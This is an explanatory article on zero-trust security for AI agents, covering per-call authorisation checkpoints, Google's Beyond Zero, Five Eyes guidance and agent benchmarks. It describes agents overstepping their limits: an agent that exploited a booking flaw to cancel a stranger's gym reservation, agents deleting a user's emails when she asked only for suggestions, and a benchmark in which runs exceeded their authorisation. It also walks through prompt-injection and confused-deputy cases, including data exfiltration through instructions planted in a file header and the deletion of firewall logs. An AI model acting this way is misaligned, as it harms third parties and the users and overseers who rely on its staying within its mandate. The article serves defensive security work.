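# Zero trust for AI agents: checking tool calls before they take effect

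## What zero trust is, and how an AI agent acts through tools

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system separately checks every request to use a resource, such as a file, a database or a payment service. The system does not approve a request just because it comes from inside the company's network or because the previous request was approved. Companies first adopted this approach for employees and their laptops.

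An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software, which carries out the actions the model proposes. A chatbot's mistake results in wrong text, but an agent with tools can place an order, move a robot, change a database or send a message. An error, or an instruction inserted by an attacker, can therefore cost money or break something before anyone reads the output, so people want to check actions before they take effect.

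### The perimeter, and why it failed

The older model of network security protects a boundary. A firewall separates the company's internal network from the internet, and the company trusts whatever is inside. An employee who logs in once can then reach a broad range of systems. Even the hardware reflected this assumption. Kindervag noted in *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) that almost every firewall came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted".

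So could anyone who took over that employee's machine. The intruder could then move from that computer to others until one of them held something worth stealing, which security people call lateral movement. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies, because a perimeter firewall is of little use against an attack from inside the network. The firewall also cannot protect staff who work from home or data held by a cloud provider. In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Simmonds (2004), of the chemicals company ICI, used the Blaster worm to show that one infected PC was enough to start an attack from inside the network.

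Kindervag's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a firm that supplied software to three big US credit bureaus. The job gave him the passwords of the bureaus' clients, and a crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the firm in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed let his partners keep downloading reports until 2002. Ford's credit company, a customer of the bureaus, eventually noticed. The US government put the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million. The thieves didn't need to break through a firewall, because the passwords evidently still worked and no one checked again whether the person using them should have them.

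### From the Jericho Forum to NIST

Critics had been arguing against perimeter security for some years by then. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group within the standards consortium The Open Group, publicised "de-perimeterisation", the idea that companies should put less trust in network location and stop relying on a single fixed defence around a large network. By 2013 the idea had become so ordinary that the forum declared success and closed (Dobson and Hietala, 2013).

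Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave zero trust its name. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) traces the term to his 2010 report, though Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept a year earlier. He wanted security professionals to "stop trusting packets as if they were people". In practice, that meant securing access to every resource wherever the request came from, giving users only the access their job needs, and inspecting and logging all traffic, including internal traffic.

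Google built a large working version of zero trust. The company began to rethink how its employees reached internal applications after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to the web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Ward and Beyer (2014) announced in *BeyondCorp* that Google was doing away with the privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications onto the open internet. Access now depended on the combination of user and device. One service kept an inventory of known devices, and another worked out how far to trust each of them. A central "access control engine" decided whether to grant access, and gateways in front of the applications enforced the decision.

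In August 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the general version on paper, as Special Publication 800-207. This is the text by Rose and colleagues. They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, with the least privilege that will do, on a network that the defender must regard as already compromised. Their seven tenets, in plain words, are these:

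1. Everything that holds data or does computing counts as a resource to protect. That includes small devices, and systems that send instructions to actuators.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Getting into one resource opens no other.
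4. The policy that decides on access takes current circumstances into account: who is asking, with which application and device, at what time, and whether the behaviour fits the usual pattern.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of its devices and trusts none of them by default. A laptop with a known vulnerability may get no connection at all.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding whether they may) come before access, and come round again during it when the policy calls for that.
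7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, its traffic and the requests it receives, and uses it to improve the rules.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and admit that few systems may meet all of them in pure form. Their definition refers to per-request decisions, but the third tenet is looser. It grants access per session, which can include a great many separate actions, and it allows a check of the requester that took place only "sometime recently".

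### One access request, step by step

Airport passengers pass through security once, and everyone in the terminal is then treated as safe. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. The officers at the scanner cannot control what a passenger does at the gate, so the only way to make the check more specific is to shrink the zone behind it. Zero trust therefore moves the checks as close to each resource as possible.

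Each check has two parts. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it accordingly. NIST splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point.

Suppose an employee wants to open the human resources database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by issuing a session key. The database communicates only with that gateway. The administrator closes the channel when the employee finishes, the session times out or the laptop fails a renewed login check. If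 the engine refuses the request, the administrator does not set up a channel.

The engine decides using a procedure that Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm. It starts with the resource requested, the software making the request, and that software's patch level. A subject database supplies the identity and privileges of the person or program making the request. An asset database holds the company's records on the laptop, which the engine compares with the laptop's current observable state. Those responsible for the HR data also set minimum requirements for access, which might include a second login factor and no connections from overseas. Threat intelligence feeds add information about current attacks and malware.

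Companies can combine these inputs in different ways. A criteria-based algorithm requires a request to meet every condition, while a score-based one weighs the evidence and compares the total with a threshold. Algorithms also differ in whether they consider recent history. Suppose an HR employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An algorithm that tracks recent history can raise an alert, but one that judges each request alone will miss the spike because the employee has permission to open each record.

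Zero trust doesn't stop every attack. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a real HR employee's credentials and laptop may still be able to read the employee database, because that account has permission to read it. After several years of running BeyondCorp, Google (2019) warned that unreliable data about employees and devices leads to incorrect access decisions.

### One tool call, step by step

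A language model produces text, so it needs other software to do anything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use other software, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.

Before the conversation starts, the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema for its arguments. A user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model replies with structured text containing the tool name "get_weather", the arguments "San Francisco, CA" and "celsius", and an identifier for the call. The model then stops generating, and no weather service has received anything yet.

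The harness, the ordinary software around the model, now reads that text. It extracts the name, the identifier and the arguments, and matches the name to a function in the developer's code. If an argument is missing, the harness can send back an error message, and Claude will typically correct the call and try again two or three times. The harness could return a security refusal in the same way, and its designer should expect Claude to try again then too.

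The next step is to supply a credential, usually a secret key or token that proves who is calling. A mail server or payment system will require one, though a public weather service may not. The harness can attach the credential itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model receives only the schema and the results, never the developer's code, so a key kept in that code need not pass through the model.

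The backend, here the weather service, carries out the request and returns "15 degrees". The harness puts this result in a new message with the matching identifier and sends it to the model along with the conversation so far. Anthropic's format gives this message the role "user", the same role as a person's messages. The model then either writes its final answer or produces another tool call, which repeats the loop.

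A refund call works the same way as the weather call. The model writes a tool name, an order number and an amount, and ordinary code has to run before the backend moves the money. A developer can make that code refuse the call, so this step is the natural place for an enforcement point.

Who controls the gap between a tool call and its execution depends on the tool. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search and code execution, and the call has usually finished before any trace of it reaches the customer's software. The customer decides beforehand whether to enable the tool. The developer's harness runs a shell tool, but a single call can start a program that makes its own requests, and a check on the original call will not cover them. A checkpoint protects a resource only if every route to the resource passes through the checkpoint, a condition known as complete mediation.

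### Four terms for what goes wrong, and for the remedy

Tool results enter the same context as the user's instructions, and they can contain text that reads like an order. Prompt injection happens when a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction and follows it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance co-written with cyber agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a simple example. An attacker sends a phishing email with malicious instructions to an inbox that an agent monitors. The agent reads the email, follows the instructions and downloads malware.

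A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone leads into using its own privileges for a person who lacks them. In another scenario from the guidance, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own write access covers them. The request contains no hidden text. Rose and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that an attacker could "theoretically trick" a software agent into doing a task for the attacker.

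Both problems get worse with ambient authority, which means permissions that apply to everything a program does because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs them. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) applies the term to an agent that receives all of its human user's permissions. Suppose a manager connects an agent to her account so that it can book meeting rooms. Her account can also open the payroll files, so the agent can open them too during every booking.

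Kindervag's report and NIST's tenets both recommend least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs. For example, a calendar bot that answers one employee's questions should have access only to that employee's meetings, so that an attacker who takes control of the bot can't see anyone else's.

In another of the directorate's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log records a trusted agent using access that the company gave it, which delays detection.

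## What carries over from networks to agents, and what does not

In NIST's version of zero trust, Rose and colleagues use "subject" for anyone or anything that requests a resource, including applications and other non-human entities. An AI agent therefore already fits the definition, but the rest of the model needs some adapting.

### The translation, part by part

| Element | On a company network | For an AI agent |
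|---|---|---|
| Subject | An employee's account and laptop | The agent, the principal it acts for, and the task |
| Resource | An application or a database | One action on one item, such as a refund for one order |
| Session | The period for which an approval lasts | The history of one task, which informs the decision on each new tool call |
| Device health | Patch level, known vulnerabilities, malware | Unmodified code and approved tools, with no good measure of what the model has read |
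| Continuous evaluation | A new check after a time-out or odd behaviour | A new decision at every tool call, with the option to withdraw permission mid-task |

Employees log in as themselves, but an agent makes requests for somebody else, so the checkpoint has to identify both the agent and that person. Valente and Zalewski ask the industry for a standard label that identifies the agent, the user who controls it and the task on every request. A company also has to know which agents it has. *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's article for the security training organisation SANS, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents.

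Access decisions for agents should cover a smaller resource than they do for networks. Permission to use a refund tool is too broad if it covers every order in the shop, so the checkpoint should decide on each refund for a specific order. Valente and Zalewski want decisions at that level however the request arrives, including through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

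A network session sets how long an approval lasts and can give the policy engine recent history to consider. For agents, only the history should carry over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adapts NIST's seven tenets in a table that requires separate authorisation for every action within a session tied to one task. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions, requires the policy engine to receive a record of the agent's earlier actions in the session. The engine can then allow or deny the next action, change its parameters, pause it for human approval, or defer it if the context is unclear.

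Device health is the hardest element to translate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code, and that companies keep a list of approved tools and versions. These checks catch tampering with an agent's software, much as a scan finds malware on a laptop, but they miss prompt injection. When an agent reads a malicious email, its software stays intact and only the text the model is working from changes.

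In principle, continuous evaluation carries over well to agents. Rose and colleagues already list reasons to recheck a subject during a session, such as elapsed time, a request for a new resource or unusual activity. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, argues that existing deployments watch for human signals such as location and device condition. An agent logs in once, then calls tools with credentials that stay valid, without triggering a new check. Kovalsky works for the security vendor Netskope, which has an interest in pointing out this gap.

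### An agent can be steered by what it reads

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a "hijacked authorised agent" on a supercomputing cluster, where many research groups share storage. Suppose a scientist works on projects A, B and C and starts an agent to analyse data from A. The agent runs under her account, so it can read the files of all three. An attacker plants instructions in the header of an image file in a shared folder. The agent reads the header, collects data from project B and sends it out inside a request to its own language model.

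Every check passes. The login is genuine, and the scientist has permission to read project B. The network monitor records encrypted traffic to an approved address. Software that looks for unusual behaviour detects only an agent reading files and submitting jobs, as it does every day. Li and colleagues therefore call checks on identity and context "necessary but insufficient".

Phishing works on employees with valid accounts, but an employee can usually tell the difference between a document she has to summarise and an order from her manager. A language model has no built-in way to make that distinction, and its whole job is often to read untrusted documents.

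Narrower permissions still help a great deal. In Valenzuela's example, an agent summarises a contract that contains hidden instructions to collect credentials and send them to a web address. The user receives a clean summary and the security team sees no alert. If the company has written down that this agent may only read documents, draft replies and return summaries, a checkpoint can stop it from sending the credentials, whatever it has read.

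Li and colleagues built a system called AEGIS on a similar principle. It starts from a task profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. A program on each machine then watches the agent's requests to the operating system, and a central service compares them with the profile. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, suspend it, or end it and revoke the credentials.

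AEGIS detected all four types of attack that the researchers implemented, with a median delay of less than a second when the machines reported once a second. The task rules alone caught 75%, and matching known attack patterns caught the rest. These are the researchers' own attacks, so a new one could be harder to detect. A small file can also leave the cluster in under a second, so AEGIS is more a way to limit damage than a check before the action. Still, its main rules are authorisation rules, and they catch actions that the older checks let through because they authorise actions based on the task instead of the user's full account.

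An agent can also stray from its task with no attacker involved. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions against its operator's policies, although neither the operator nor an adversary told it to. Filtering every malicious instruction out of what an agent reads would not prevent these incidents.

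### One session can contain thousands of actions

An employee might open the HR database, read a few records and log out, but an agent asked to reconcile a quarter's invoices might make 2,000 tool calls. If the policy engine grants access only at the start of a session, all 2,000 calls rely on that one decision, including any the agent makes after reading a malicious invoice.

Valente and Zalewski claim that Google's older systems are under strain because they must authorise "tens of millions" of machine actions per second. Their abstract refers to thousands of decisions per second, and neither figure has a source. Still, the number of authorisations is plausibly rising, which makes delays a practical problem. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that a slow or unreachable checkpoint holds up the work behind it. The invoice agent would face such a delay 2,000 times, compared with once in the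 morning for an employee.

The checkpoint needs the session history as well as the current call, because a long series of individually permitted reads can copy the whole database. In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, each decision depends on the task and on what has already happened in it.

An attacker can also divide the work among several agents. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, one agent puts sensitive data in a shared folder and another reads it and sends it out. AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it shortly afterwards. Ordinary collaboration presumably produces the same pattern fairly often, so a busy research cluster would be a hard test for that rule.

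### An agent may have no habits to compare with

The HR employee in the previous section stood out because she suddenly opened far more records than usual. Rose and colleagues also mention an accountant who usually works in business hours and logs in at night from an unfamiliar place. Neither signal means much for an agent, which can work at any hour and may suddenly request many records because somebody asked for a report.

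Valenzuela makes the same point about detection software. People have schedules, and conventional service accounts usually perform one function with a small set of calls, but agents follow neither pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the same prompt can lead to different actions, partly because the model's output involves chance.

Yet Valenzuela and the agencies both advise companies to record an agent's normal behaviour and watch for deviations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, also want departures from "established operational patterns" to trigger a security assessment. Such monitoring can work for an agent that only sorts support tickets. It will be much less useful for a general assistant whose user asks for something different every morning, so how well the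 analogy with networks holds here depends on how broad the agent's job is.

Valenzuela recommends honey tokens, which are fake credentials or similar bait placed where no legitimate task would touch them. They can raise an alarm even for a new agent with no record of past behavior, because any agent that uses one has gone outside its job.

### Google's Beyond Zero

In May 2026 Valente and Zalewski proposed a successor to BeyondCorp that moves the trust boundary from the application to the single action on a single piece of data. Fixed rules that always apply form what they call the floor. Above the floor, a reasoning engine made up of several AI systems evaluates the user, the agent and the data together, then allows the action, denies it or issues a challenge.

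AI systems do much of their work before anyone makes a request. They turn HR records, project assignments and documents into simple labels, such as "currently working for customers A, B and C" for an employee. The engine can look these labels up quickly when a request arrives. A slower analysis covers longer periods of activity and might show that someone has opened 500% more files than their colleagues.

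A challenge blocks the action until the user provides something extra, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval. A containment takes away some or all of the user's access. The user can sometimes lift a containment by passing a challenge, but in some cases only the security team can lift it, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

The paper's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports. When an employee prompts it, it tries to open a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp checks the agent and the employee, and allows the access because both have valid certificates and identities and may read sales reports. Valente and Zalewski don't explain why permission to read sales reports would give access to a planning document. The likely reason is that BeyondCorp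 treats the application as the boundary, and both kinds of document are in Drive.

Beyond Zero also uses context about the employee and the document. The employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast, and recent attempts to open loosely related files have raised the employee's risk score. The document contains company-level strategy that normally only the Strategy and Finance teams open. It is labeled Highly Confidential because someone could use it for insider trading. A policy allows people to open such data only if they have a work assignment that requires it, and this employee has none.

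The system therefore issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open this document, which guards against an agent acting on its own. They must then get approval from the team that owns the data. Meanwhile the system runs the slower analysis of the employee's recent activity, which may find signs that they have been trying to take data out of the company. In the example, the employee fails the challenges, the analysis finishes, and the system contains the employee. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to send only a tiny share of such decisions to human reviewers and make the rest itself.

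SalesGenie is stopped by an ordinary fixed rule that denies access without an assignment. An older system could apply the same rule if somebody had labelled the document and recorded the assignment correctly. The AI mainly contributes by producing those labels at scale, and a wrong label would lead to a wrong decision. The example also leaves out the case of an innocent employee whose agent has read a malicious file. That employee would answer the first challenge with "no, I didn't ask for this", and the paper doesn't explain how the system would then treat them.

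Valente and Zalewski report no measurements of missed attacks, false alarms, delay or cost. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, Google's announcement of the project, say that early internal prototypes and deployments are improving the detection of access abuse and the protection of intellectual property. They give no figures but promise further papers with implementation data. InfoQ's news article on Valente and Zalewski quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and notes that some components don't exist yet. Other critics in the article object to letting a model decide on access at all. The argument for Beyond Zero's design is good, but there is almost no public evidence yet that it works.

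### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance on 1 May 2026. It was the first on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the five countries involved, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, which counts more than 100 recommendations in its 30 pages. The agencies divide the risks into five categories:

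- Privilege risks come from agents with more access than they need, and from attackers who steal or imitate an agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks include third-party components that nobody has vetted, and permission checks that run only once.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart.
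- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent can invent a result, and the next can accept it as true.
- Accountability risks appear when several agents share a task such as approving payments, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them caused the error.

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with the procurement agent from the previous section. They add that other agents gradually came to trust its actions, so a compromise could have spread beyond contracts and payments. Most of what went wrong violates existing zero trust rules, such as least privilege and repeated checks.

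To illustrate design risk, the agencies describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. To save time, the system caches the decision to allow access, meaning it stores the decision and reuses it instead of checking again. When an attacker takes over the scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on the old decision, so it can use sensitive account-management functions that should have needed a new check each time. Because the company hasn't properly separated its agents, the attacker can then reach the ones that handle billing and refunds, and does so.

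This scenario shows that a checkpoint can fail even when every call passes through it. If it reuses a decision from this morning, that decision doesn't reflect anything that has happened since. A designer who caches decisions to handle thousands of calls has to limit how long each decision lasts and which actions it covers.

The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do or whether the task is needed at all. A company that followed this strictly wouldn't deploy the procurement agent. The guidance also includes rules for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents to agree and a human to approve, so the agencies seem to expect that some organisations will go further than they recommend. They present the restriction as temporary, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

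### Extending zero trust or going beyond it

The agencies want companies to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, lists this recommendation first. Valenzuela likewise writes that NIST's arrangement applies directly, with a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. But Valente and Zalewski write that the model built around the application boundary "is reaching its end of life".

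These positions are closer than they sound. Valente and Zalewski are criticising BeyondCorp's application-level checks, but in the NIST text, Rose and colleagues wanted access rules to be as granular as possible, down to the privileges needed for the requested action. Computer Weekly's *NSA urges continuous checks to achieve zero trust* describes US guidance from January 2026 that already called for rigorous checks on all access requests. In the article, Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni says that many programmes rely on coarse checkpoints while the real risk is inside the applications. His complaint applies to human users as much as to agents.

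The Five Eyes agencies also ask for a central policy decision point that verifies every request while the agent is running, which is very close to Beyond Zero's first principle. They concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. Valente and Zalewski describe their model as an extension of zero trust and keep the fixed rules. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, had already recommended combining conventional controls with defences that use AI reasoning.

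The agencies and Google disagree more about automation. The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before it happens. Google's design also includes human approval, but it gives the reasoning engine much more discretion. Valente and Zalewski suggest that the engine could eventually skip some security-key checks when the risk looks low. The agencies also support some automated checking, since they recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy.

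The clearest disagreement is about what companies should do until the controls are better. The agencies advise them to keep agents away from sensitive data, while Google is building controls for agents that work with it. Most companies will find the agencies' advice easier to follow, because they buy much of their software and can't check individual actions inside a purchased application unless the supplier provides a way to do it. Valente and Zalewski list a way to make such checks among the things the industry still has to build.

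## Permission and correctness are different questions

The Five Eyes agencies and Google both want a check on every action, but an action can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose a shop's support agent proposes to refund $40 for a kettle. The agent needs permission to make the refund, and the shop must also owe the customer $40. A written rule can settle whether the agent has permission, but whether the shop owes the money depends on what happened to the kettle.

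### What each question depends on

Authorisation depends on six inputs: the agent, its principal, the action, the resource, the arguments and the trusted state. In the kettle example, these are the support agent, the shop, "refund", order 1182, $40, and the total the agent has already refunded today. Trusted state means facts that the checkpoint reads from a source the agent can't alter, such as a clock or a payment ledger.

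Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, define nearly the same function for a checkpoint they built at the software company Redpanda Data. The function takes the agent, the action, the resource, the complete arguments and the trusted state, and returns permit, deny or defer, where defer means holding the call until someone outside the agent decides. Every call starts denied, and only a rule from the data's owner can make it eligible. Whoever builds the agent can narrow that permission but can't widen it.

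*Before the Tool Call* (2026) adds that no model should take part in the decision, so that the same inputs always produce the same answer. The function fails closed, returning a denial if the agent's identity is invalid or the policy is unavailable.

Whether an action is correct depends on the facts and the task. The refund is correct if the kettle cost $40, the customer sent it back, and the agent's task was to settle that return. The agent's permissions contain none of this information. If the shop lowers the refund limit to $30 this afternoon, the agent is no longer allowed to issue the same refund, although the shop still owes the customer the money.

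Some researchers now specify correctness and permission separately when they test agents. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), each of 201 office tasks has a list of conditions the final state must meet and a separate list of changes the user authorised. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series. The run meets its goal because the meeting is gone, but cancelling the series isn't on the list of authorised changes. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met their goal also included an unauthorised change.

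That figure depends partly on how the benchmark treats ambiguous requests, where it counts any change as unauthorised if the agent makes it before asking for clarification. Without the ambiguous requests, the figure falls to 4.1%.

### The four combinations

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to $100 per order. Its refunds can then fall into any of four groups:

| | The refund is right | The refund is wrong |
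|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | $40 for a kettle that came back | $40 for a kettle that the customer kept |
| **Forbidden** | $140 that the shop owes for a returned coat | $50,000 that an attacker's message asked for |

The $40 refund for the kettle the customer kept passes the checkpoint, and no limit on refund size would catch it without also blocking legitimate refunds. The coat is the opposite case, because the customer deserves the money but the agent has to refuse or pass the case to someone with a higher limit.

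*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, calls a task "blocked by design" when the policy forbids an action that the task requires. An agent that stops rather than break the policy has behaved properly, even though a test that counts only finished tasks would record a failure.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents finish a task and how often they overstep. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified what counted as finishing and which actions the user hadn't authorised. They ran each task with four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test software didn't block the unauthorised actions, so only the agent's reading of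 its instructions could stop it from taking them.

The agent finished the task without overstepping in about 74.6% of the runs, and finished it but overstepped in 17.6%. In another 6.3%, it stayed within bounds but didn't finish. In the remaining 1.5%, it overstepped and didn't finish. In one of those runs, the user had asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps before answering.

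These groups only roughly match the four in the table, because an agent can finish a task without doing it correctly. The researchers also counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so the true rate of overstepping could be higher.

### The gym booking

ABC News in Australia reported on 10 August 2026 that a man it called Andrew had used an AI agent to book his morning gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model tools and lets it work on its own. The agent reserved places further ahead than the gym allowed, by weeks or months depending on the account.

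Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply. The agent had found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling whose reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, and reported that "it actually went through". That moved Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to put the other person back, it said it couldn't, according to the technology magazine Information Age.

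The public evidence is mostly Andrew's own account and his messages with the agent. Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still treated the report as a useful warning and published advice the next day.

IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* explains that a gym's website showed members the booking limits, but the system underneath didn't enforce them, so it let an AI agent do things the gym's rules didn't allow. A successful response from a server therefore doesn't prove the agent had permission.

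The agent did fairly well if judged only against Andrew's requests. It got him the early bookings and moved him one place up the list. The directorate's notice calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means reaching a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent.

A checkpoint on Andrew's side could have blocked the cancellation with a simple rule that the agent may cancel only bookings in Andrew's name. Blocking the early bookings would have required a rule about dates, which Andrew could have written only if he knew the gym's limit. The gym is in a much better position to enforce its own rules, because its server receives requests from every member's agent.

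### The firewall logs

In the Five Eyes scenario, an update agent deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider outside the IT group added the deletion to an ordinary request for a security patch. The scenario involves no shortcut and no software flaw.

The patch is both permitted and correct. A checkpoint that checks only the agent's permissions will also allow the deletion, because the agent's account can write to those files. But this insider has no authority to delete firewall logs, so a checkpoint that also checks the requester's authority should block it. Millstone and colleagues' function has no separate input for the requester, which is why the definition above includes the principal.

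In this scenario the agent understood the insider's request and did exactly what it was asked, so it would pass a test of whether it had completed its instructions. But deleting the logs was wrong for the company, which owns them and may need them to investigate an attack. Companies can avoid relying on the agent's judgement here by giving agents no write access to logs, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

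### What the principal wanted

Zhang and colleagues open with Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent gives her the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. She checks and finds that the deleted emails were only promotions.

Emily had asked the agent for suggestions, so she didn't want it to delete any email. Her account allows the agent to delete email, and its judgement of each message was sound, so neither an ordinary permission check nor a check of whether the messages were worth keeping would have caught the problem.

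The reverse can also happen. The insider wanted a deletion that he had no authority to order. A person's wishes can therefore be a reason to hold an agent back, but they can't create a permission that the person doesn't have.

Andrew's wishes are less clear. One reader of Schneier's blog asked why he was alarmed, given that he had asked to move up the list. He probably wanted the place but didn't want a stranger removed to make room for him, and he had no reason to say so because he didn't know the agent could remove people. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a pattern across dozens of AI breaches in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means. Andrew had asked only for a place in a class, and according to IBTimes UK, the offences in Australian law that might apply require proof that a person knew the access or change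 was unauthorised.

Sometimes only the user knows which action is correct. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject. No permission or company record shows which one the user meant. The system instructions told every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on such tasks.

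Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. Asking may not be the cause, since agents that ask may simply be more careful. The difference persisted, though, after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task.

An agent can also take more than it needs without changing anything. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent uses with the smallest set that would satisfy the user's literal request. This standard is strict, since a user might welcome some extra help, but the people who reviewed the extra calls mostly didn't value them, especially when the request was precise.

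Some systems try to turn the user's wishes into rules. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, which uses a language model to derive permissions from the task and then checks that each call matches them exactly. On clearly specified tasks, it let all 100 legitimate runs through without asking the user. It also blocked all 634 adversarial calls, including ones that changed the amount or recipient of a transfer. Google Cloud now has a policy engine that compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

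Deriving rules from a request works well for "pay Anna $50", which specifies the amount and the recipient, but less well for "sort out my bills", which specifies neither. The rules also have to stay within the company's own limits. Otherwise, the insider's message would have authorised the deletion of the logs.

Google's Chrome browser uses separate mechanisms to control its agent. PYMNTS's *Google Adds Security Layers to Safeguard Agentic Browsing With Chrome* describes a second model that vets the agent's actions without reading the untrusted web pages. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task and asks the user to confirm critical steps. The website limit is a form of authorisation, while the confirmation lets users say whether they want the action.

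### The arithmetic of 500 refunds

Suppose the shop's agent makes 500 refunds a day, averaging $40 each. If it is 99% accurate, about five of the refunds are wrong. At the average size, they cost the shop about $200 a day.

Suppose the refund tool has no upper limit, and a customer's message manipulates the agent into refunding $50,000. That one refund costs as much as 250 days of ordinary mistakes. Even if it happened once every hundred days, it would cost an average of $500 a day, more than double the cost of the ordinary mistakes.

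If the shop improved the agent to 99.9% accuracy, the agent would make one wrong refund every two days and ordinary mistakes would cost about $20 a day, but the manipulated call could still take $50,000.

The shop could instead leave the agent as it is and limit its authority to $100 per refund and $25,000 per day. The agent would make mistakes as often as before, but a single call could lose at most $100. An attacker would need 250 refunds of $100 to reach the daily limit, and if the agent had already paid its usual $20,000 to real customers that day, only $5,000 would be left to steal.

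The limits have drawbacks. The customer with the $140 coat has to wait for a person, and an attacker who uses up the day's allowance in the morning leaves nothing for honest customers for the rest of the day. A daily limit also doesn't cap the total loss, so if nobody notices the theft, the shop could lose $175,000 in a week.

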